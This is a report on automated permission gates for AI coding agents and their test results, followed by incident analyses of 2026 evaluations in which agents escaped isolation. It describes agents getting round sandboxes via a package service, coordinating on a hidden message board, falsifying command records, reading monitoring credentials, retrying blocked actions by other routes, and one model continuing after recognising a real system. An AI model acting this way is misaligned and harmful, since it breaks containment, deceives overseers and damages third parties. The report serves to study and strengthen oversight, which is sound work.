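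The study also compared two ways of granting permission, neither of which involved monitoring a command's effect. Deleting a folder can be harmless or disastrous depending on what it contains, and even a careful reader may be unable to tell which from the command's text. Participants in the flight and spacecraft experiments could check gauges that showed the state of the system. To compare a gate with direct monitoring of an agent, a study would have to give people equivalent information, such as a list of the files that had changed, and count how often they noticed damage in time to undo it.

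## Tests of automated permission gates for AI agents

In the study of 1,053 testers, both the people and the gate had to judge a command from text before it ran. Researchers have since tested a gate that also receives a record of what the command did. Interpreting their results requires knowing what information ordinary gates receive and how often they miss commands they should block.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

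Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, the day Willison (2026) described it in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository, and the agent proposes a command that would delete branches on a shared server. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes gives the order of the checks, and the company's engineering article describes the classifier:

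1. Claude Code compares the action with fixed rules written by the user or the user's organisation. A rule can allow the action, block it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder, with exceptions such as a list of protected files.
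3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and most web requests, goes to the classifier, a second AI model. Its first stage answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage receives the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

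The branch deletion would reach the classifier. Anthropic expects the classifier to block it, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of earlier commands, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach the classifier. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell without the removed text whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

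Anthropic has since made a few facts about the state of the system available to the classifier again. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code runs, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, since the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in the other, as Anthropic explained in August. These checks add a small amount of direct monitoring to the gate.

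After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At launch, it ended the run if no user was there to answer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it only withholds the blocked action in an unattended run, and the agent keeps working.

If the classifier gives no answer, Claude Code blocks the action. If the usual classifier model is unavailable, Claude Code may use the agent's own model to review the agent's actions. The check on a helper agent's finished work is more permissive. If the classifier cannot review that work, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work.

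The gate therefore mostly fails safe when an answer is missing, but not when the answer is wrong. The track circuits at Fort Totten had the same weakness. They stopped trains when a signal was lost, but a false signal could let trains through.

### How Codex's auto-review decides

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines Codex to a "sandbox", typically the current workspace, with no network access by default. In Auto-review, a second Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as editing a file elsewhere or contacting a blocked site. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer receives relevant command outputs and the main agent's visible messages, though not that agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

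Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. It reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four denials and asked the user after the other three, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720.

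All seven denied requests may have been harmless, so the denials can't be counted as disasters averted. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer also approved 99.1%. At that rate, it would deny six or seven out of 720 harmless requests.

### Fixed limits and learned judgement

If the operating system has cut off the network, an agent cannot send data out, however the request is worded, just as the Therac-20's hardware prevented an overdose whatever its program did. People can check this limit by reading the rule and confirming that the system enforces it, but they can assess a learned classifier only by trying it on examples, and its answer may change with the wording.

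*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a fixed filter in front of a mock web service. Coding agents worked on tasks that tempted them to use forbidden routes, with their usual permission prompts switched off. With the filter in place, agents made 11 forbidden requests across five of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all of them. Without the filter, such requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs, although those runs also used a different instruction file.

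Blocking 11 out of 11 requests would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. The filter's design is a better reason to trust it, since the filter contains no AI model and blocks every request to a listed route. By contrast, Dhuri found that a page of written rules in the repository worked only as advice.

But a fixed rule covers only what its author listed. An agent allowed to edit a project inside a sandbox can still ruin that project, and a rule against all deletions would block some that users want. Both companies therefore combine fixed rules with case-by-case judgement. Internally, OpenAI allows network destinations it expects, blocks those it does not want, and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code's classifier also enforces restrictions that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push". However, these restrictions can be lost when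 Claude Code shortens a long transcript, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

### What the tests found

Anthropic published its first figures around the launch in March, based on real work by its employees. The dangerous set contained 52 actions by Claude that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. The complete gate missed 17% of these, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

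The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 but let through about five more of the 52 dangerous actions. Because there were only 52, the 95% confidence interval for the two-stage miss rate of 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change, as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

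Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. Apollo then repeated the test, including on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

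On the unseen attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate started at 12%, the old misses would fall to 6% and the new ones would add 1.8%, for a total of 7.8%. The new misses would therefore cancel almost a third of the improvement. Anyone who modifies a gate needs to retest it on the cases it used to handle correctly.

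Trębacz and colleagues also used synthetic cases, in which Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Across three types of attack, it denied 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in content the agent had read. That rate fell to 90.2% when attacks that deleted or altered data were included, though the researchers considered most of the additional missed actions not serious enough to block.

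### A test with ambiguous requests

For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could match and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. The forbidden items closely resembled the authorised ones. For example, the user might ask the agent to cancel an old job for ticket 4812 when the cluster also held similarly named jobs belonging to other people.

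The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them exceeded its authority. Auto mode let through 115 of these, or 81%. Fifty-one of those were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The test environments kept lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and the agent often edited a list directly when it could not find the proper command. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review them through version control. This is reasonable for source code but less so for files that control a running system.

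The classifier reviewed 91 of the unauthorised actions and blocked 27 (30%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed (32%), so it did no better than blocking at random.

Those totals combine tasks with very different results. When the agent cancelled jobs, the gate blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and six of 57 authorised ones, so it was clearly making a useful distinction. When the agent restarted services, the gate blocked one of four unauthorised actions and 13 of 40 authorised ones. Across all 128 requests, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to just 32.8%.

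| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real actions by Claude | 17% |
| Anthropic, at launch | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, before and after changes | Synthetic attacks in real sessions | 12%, then 7% |
| The study of 1,053 testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
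| Ji and colleagues, whole gate | 142 unauthorised actions | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | 91 unauthorised actions | 70% |

### Why the miss rates differ

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets close together. The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, but a command to cancel a job looks ordinary, and recognising the mistake requires knowing who owns the job. The agent may have looked this up, but the classifier does not receive the result.

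The tests also count different things. The 81% includes file edits that skip the classifier, so it measures the protection a user gets from the whole system in that environment, while the 70% measures only the classifier. The gap matters less to a developer whose project folder contains only source code than to one whose folder contains live records.

Anthropic's set of 52 real actions includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. Unnoticed mistakes may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Ji and colleagues tested the gate in its first weeks, and it has changed since then, so today's version may not miss the same 81%.

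A gate's overall miss rate therefore depends on what share of the agent's dangerous actions are ambiguous, which in turn depends on what people ask the agent to do. If a gate missed 11% of clear-cut dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones, its overall miss rate would be 17% when one in ten dangerous actions was ambiguous and about 40% when half were.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in ordinary use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

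This comparison is valuable because it measures what happened rather than what a gate decided. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or been more careful. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often sessions were flagged in each mode. If, hypothetically, the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order of the two modes.

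In a test commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the permission checks turned off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the gate to stop. The result is mainly evidence about the models and only weak evidence about the gate, just as a year without an overfill is weak evidence that a tank's high-level switch works.

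With full access, the same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which left more attacks for the protection to block. With auto-review, they succeeded 5.83% of the time. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results. Willison hoped that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Giving the gate evidence of a command's effects

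The text of a command may not contain enough information for even the most capable approver to judge whether it is safe. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". This deletes only temporary files in one project, but in another, the project's build instructions make it delete the source code and its history.

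Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and holds back the output. A tracing program records what the command does, and Caper reduces this record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or other secrets. An AI approver compares the report with the user's request. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed workspace, so the command runs only once and the approver has judged its actual result. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

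Wu and colleagues tested whether this evidence helps by building 102 tasks in which a tool looks harmless but deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a gate that blocked everything would prevent the harm but fail on the twins.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
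| No approver | 71.6% | None |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The same model acted as approver in the last three rows. Predicting the effects from the command and its files prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it led the approver to flag most safe commands as suspicious. Observing the effects let the approver distinguish safe commands from harmful ones. This is close to the comparison that the tester study lacked, and it favours measuring the state over judging the request.

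Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 tasks designed by other researchers. Without an approver, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Part of the difference between auto mode and Caper came from the surrounding software. When Wu and colleagues installed Caper inside Claude Code in place of the usual classifier, the rate was 10.0%. They ran auto mode with a classifier model from OpenAI and an agent from another company, so the 14.8% rate does not measure the product's performance with Anthropic's models.

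Showing a weaker approver the observed effects was not enough to prevent harm. The share of safe twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Similarly, some participants in the Berlin experiments opened every relevant reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

The timing of the check also mattered. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the hidden-tool tasks ended in harm. On SABER the rate was 21.2%, slightly higher than with no approver. Monitoring after the event can replace a gate only when the damage is reversible, which the leak of a password is not, and someone will reverse it.

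Caper can hold a command's effects provisionally only inside its isolated workspace. It cannot undo a sent email or a change to a remote database, so it has to block outside connections or simulate the replies. It observes only one run, and a program may behave differently at another time or in another environment. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper. In these tests, Caper added only about 0.5 seconds to each allowed command and raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019.

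### Comparing an 11% miss rate with industrial standards

A gate that misses 11% of dangerous actions falls just short of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which requires a PFD below 0.1. The 7% from Apollo's attacks would be inside the band and the 17% from real actions outside it. If an agent proposes ten dangerous actions and the gate has an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is

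1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

or 69%. To bring this below 10%, the gate would have to miss no more than about 1% of dangerous actions.

The comparison shows how large an 11% miss rate is, but it cannot be used to assign the gate a safety integrity level. Testing the classifier more often would not change its miss rate because, as with other software, that rate does not measure the fraction of time the classifier is out of service.

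The demand rate is another obstacle, because the PFD bands are meant for systems with no more than one demand a year. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The gate would face about 37 demands a year and miss about four. A company with 1,000 such agents could expect 11 misses a day. These rates are invented, but they show why a large organisation may need a better gate than one that seems adequate to a single developer.

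### Errors that the gate and the agent share

The 69% also depends on the misses being independent. Suppose instead that the gate always misses 11% of the kinds of dangerous action and always catches the rest. The average miss rate is the same, but an agent that picks one kind at random and tries it ten times now has only an 11% chance of getting through, and if it does, all ten attempts succeed.

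A gate's miss rate in use also depends on the agent's own judgement. An agent that is trying to help will usually propose a dangerous action only if it has misjudged the action as acceptable, so most of the dangerous actions that reach the gate are ones an AI model has already got wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 possible dangerous actions, of which the gate would miss 50 and the agent would propose 100. A test that samples the 1,000 at random would find a 5% miss rate. If the agent's errors are unrelated to the gate's, the gate would miss about five of the 100 proposed actions. If the agent and gate tend to misread the same requests, the gate might miss 25 of the 100, and its miss rate in use would be 25%.

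Shared errors between the agent and the gate might help explain why the gate missed more of Claude's real mistakes than of Apollo's planted attacks. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model Ji and colleagues used as their agent, so shared errors may have contributed to their result too. But the cases also differed in difficulty, and none of these tests compared a gate from the agent's own model family with an equally capable gate from another family while keeping the agent the same.

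Choosing the agent and classifier from different model families would not remove every error they share. In Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode, the two models came from different companies, but 62.7% of the hidden-tool tasks still ended in harm. When Caper replaced the classifier and the two models stayed the same, the figure was 6.9%. Lack of information was evidently a more important common cause of failure there than any similarity between the models.

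Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, found a similar limit with fixed rules. One rule blocked an action if any required check failed, while the other added up weighted warning signs. An AI model that had not seen the rules wrote 79 cases that should have been blocked, and each rule let through 35. Both rules relied on the same detectors, so neither could catch a problem that no detector covered.

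The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of what this means for adding a second AI gate. Two gates that each miss 11% would together miss about 1.2% if their errors were independent. If half of each gate's misses came from shared causes, they would together miss

0.055 + 0.055² ≈ 0.058

or nearly 6%. The one-half is an assumption. Measuring the real figure would require running both gates on the same dangerous actions and counting the ones that both miss.

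### Agents that keep trying

When a gate blocks an agent's action, the agent still has a task to finish, and both Claude Code and Codex encourage it to find a safer route. This is usually useful, but if the agent seeks the same dangerous result by another route, the gate has to catch every attempt. This problem does not arise with an overflow switch on a fuel tank, because the tank does not try to get around the switch.

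If the gate has an independent 11% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 90% of the time. The protection therefore depends heavily on how many blocks are allowed before the agent is stopped. A rule that stops the agent after three blocks in a row may not help if the agent takes harmless, approved actions between blocked ones, so both systems also count blocks over a longer period.

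Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An identical command will probably get the same decision, which makes repetition less dangerous than the calculation suggests. But an agent that changes its approach after each block may find an action the gate allows much sooner than it would through random attempts. Both companies instruct their agents not to work around a block, but this relies on the agent's cooperation. Trębacz and colleagues also monitor for agents that try to game the reviewer, and they warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

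A test of single commands cannot measure this kind of persistence. A better test would give the agent a goal it can reach only by crossing a boundary, let it continue after each block, and record whether it ever gets through. The 2026 breaches provide some evidence of what agents do in that situation outside a planned test.

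## Incident reports: AI agents that passed barriers assumed to hold

When OpenAI and Anthropic test how well their models can attack computer systems, they switch off many of the safeguards that protect the public, because they want to measure everything the model can do. They then rely on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. This resembles the planned bypass of a protective function under IEC 61511, with isolation as the compensating measure. In July 2026, both companies discovered that agents had got out of such tests and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had defeated the isolation, while Anthropic's had met no barrier because a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet.

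### OpenAI's isolation and its one opening

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the first case. During security tests, agents got around their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents came from ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations.

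The agents had no direct internet connection but needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared package service that could fetch it from outside. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used this service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. The package service was a common cause of failure for what had looked like two separate barriers, isolation from the internet and isolation from other agents.

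In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI's slow response. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None, according to Green |
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
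| 4–5 July | Agent traffic made the package service unavailable, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
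| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents and told Hugging Face |

The break-in began about 46 days after the first observation and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. That alert was accurate, and the responders connected it to the right evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. In HSE's model of an alarm, the failure came after a largely correct diagnosis. The leaders responsible for incident response also still did not know about the message board in early July, by OpenAI's account. A more sensitive alarm would not have solved either problem.

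OpenAI responded more strongly to the outage, but addressed only part of the fault. It removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported the main one to the manufacturer. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later. OpenAI had also left the research model unchanged. It had trained that model while the first message board and the route to the internet existed, and the model's agents soon created a new board. Supervisors at Buncefield had similarly got their gauge moving again without finding out why it stuck.

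### Why the barrier faced so many demands

Each attempt to get out was a demand on the isolation, and the test itself made such attempts frequent. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. Removing the impossible tasks would have reduced the demands on the isolation without making it any stronger.

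The number of agents mattered too. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

or 86%. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents. If the agents cannot communicate, about two of them will get out on average. With a message board, the first one to succeed can tell all the others. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

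None of these agents told a person what was happening. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases where an agent considered doing so. The attack lost much of its strength at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them unexpectedly. OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until a week later.

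### Anthropic's missing barrier

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed.

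All three incidents involved test environments belonging to an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, and asked it to break into a fictional target. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, Claude scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application.

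Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed anything, nor had the first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact. Nobody had set up an alarm that would go off if the isolation was missing, so the months without an alarm were no evidence that the isolation worked.

On the connected machines, the isolation was missing in every run, so its probability of failure on demand was 1. The figure of one in 23,500 is therefore not the isolation's failure rate. Whether anyone was harmed depended on whether Claude looked beyond the fictional network and what it found there. Anthropic does not say how many runs had a live connection, so the rate of harm among those runs is unknown.

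### A defeated barrier and an absent one

The simplest proof test of isolation is to try to contact an outside address from inside the test environment.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| State of the barrier | Present, but with undiscovered faults | Absent |
| Result of a simple connection test | Probably a pass | An immediate failure |
| Warnings before the companies investigated | Several | None |
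| What was missing | A decision to stop the run | Someone, or something, checking the records |

A test that takes seconds would have exposed Anthropic's problem in April, but it would probably not have helped OpenAI. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls correctly blocked one of its agents from reaching the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. A useful test would have had to search for unknown routes about as inventively as the agents did.

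Anthropic's records already contained the evidence, and a review found the incidents within about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests. After the reactor's automatic shutdown failed at Salem, the operators also had data that nobody had compared. At OpenAI, people had received warnings and investigated them. More monitoring might have fixed Anthropic's problem, but OpenAI also needed a rule for how to respond to an alarming result.

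Neither company could safely have relied on the victims for detection. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, replaced credentials and locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, but two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing. A public software registry automatically removed Claude's harmful package after about an hour, but by then the package had run on 15 systems.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. That is reasonable for most of what happened, because Claude had false information about where it was. It is less convincing for the four runs by Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic warns that these were not controlled comparisons,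 and the models faced different situations, so one stop is weak evidence that a newer model can serve as its own interlock.

### Testing the claim about a reasoning monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. A reasoning monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads this text and alerts people to signs of trouble. OpenAI claims that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

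A monitor could plausibly have given more than a day's warning. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main message board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. At about 08:00 on 9 July, one agent's reasoning mentioned asking the others for Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI's timeline puts the first disclosure of internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, almost 54 hours after the board began and nearly 45 hours after the mention of credentials. An alarm at any time before 04:38 on 10 July would have come more than a day before the disclosure.

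A monitor would also have had plenty to find. Agents often wrote openly that the activity was outside the intended task. One acknowledged this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence of agents trying to disguise their reasoning.

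None of this shows that the monitor would have worked. Wijk and colleagues can confirm that the warning signs existed, but the terms of the investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after the incident and acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour. Its monitoring may therefore catch this case but still miss one its developers have not studied.

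The rate of false alarms is missing. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs would produce 200 false alarms in a single experiment. Staff might start to ignore them, as controllers did before the Fort Totten collision. A convincing test would run the monitor on a mix of ordinary work and incidents its developers had not seen, and count both misses and false alarms.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts because there was too much text for people to read. An early search for deception missed agents falsifying the records of their commands. A later, more specific search led to clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Since copies of the same model had joined the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled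 them. A monitor and an agent from the same model family may excuse the same behaviour for the same reasons.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs or attempts. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible. Still, a monitor should not have to rely on a record that the agent can change.

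Reading an agent's reasoning is also a somewhat indirect way to monitor the hazard. It can show what an agent believes or plans, often before any harm occurs, but the safety-critical quantity in these tests was whether traffic left the isolated network. In the Anthropic run that published harmful software, Claude Mythos 5 first wrote that doing so would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A reasoning monitor might have raised the alarm at the first thought or accepted the second, especially if it had also been told that the test was isolated. An instrument that counted outside connections would have given the same reading whatever Claude believed. The two measurements complement each other, because the reasoning can give an earlier warning.

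Even a perfect monitor would only have paged the security team. On 27 June, staff had received an accurate alert and let the run continue.

### Remedies and their industrial counterparts

OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work, and plans to have its own AI models search continuously for ways around them. These are proof tests, with the advantage that the tester can look for faults nobody has listed. However, a pass means only that this tester did not find a way around the controls in the time it had, and a more capable model might find one.

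The rebuilt package service kept agents off the internet for less than two days, so a weekly probe could easily have come too late. Thousands of agents trying to get past a barrier will often find a fault before the next scheduled test does, as with any interlock that faces frequent demands. OpenAI would get more protection by probing an environment thoroughly before a run and after any change than by relying on occasional tests during the run.

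A second group of remedies adds independent layers of protection. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and restricts network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. During its initial response, it also removed the package service from the research environment. These changes address the weakness that made one shared service a way around two kinds of isolation, provided the layers do not share credentials or administrators.

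The monitoring has to be independent as well. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Those credentials might have let them interfere with the system that was supposed to detect them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose, but do not test, monitoring through a one-way channel. The monitor would receive copies of an agent's actions and network traffic, but would not query the agent, change its inputs or write to storage that the agent can reach. It would report its findings separately to an independent person or control system. This design resembles the NRC's requirement for displays that are independent of a reactor's protection computers.

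OpenAI's new rules on stopping a run address the mistake of 27 June most directly. When its monitors find concerning activity, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and for the most severe alerts it pages people at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure. In June, by contrast, the run continued unless somebody saw a sufficient reason to end it.

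If staff met both targets, they would pause a run within about an hour. On 19 July, they began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert, and by then the agents had read the secrets and gained full control of a host machine. As of its August report, OpenAI was also planning a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page, much as the tank's high-level switch acts if the operator does not respond to the alarm.

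Green reports that some of these changes were tested in September, when an agent used another unintended route to reach an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed again, but this time someone noticed, and OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model. One such event cannot show how reliable the new arrangements are. Green adds that outside researchers keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites, so the known incidents may not be the only ones.

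Outsiders have had limited means of checking the remedies. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, with a scope agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals. They could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for the kind of access the NTSB has. NTSB investigators at Fort Totten could test the equipment itself.

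### Would better sandboxing be enough?

Ordinary engineering would arguably have prevented much of this. Working isolation would have stopped all three Anthropic incidents, even if Claude had behaved the same way. Green points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it left in place an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* argues that a proper sandbox is a claim that someone can prove false, so its users need to trust a specification rather than an agent. This is an advantage because engineers can test whether a network connection is closed far more easily than they can predict what an agent will do after reading an unfamiliar document.

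Critics reply that the sandbox is also software and has faults. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. The tester had expected OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape, and it did so often enough to remove all of the tester's doubt. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. These are arguments against relying on any one sandbox, but stronger isolation could still make escapes much rarer.

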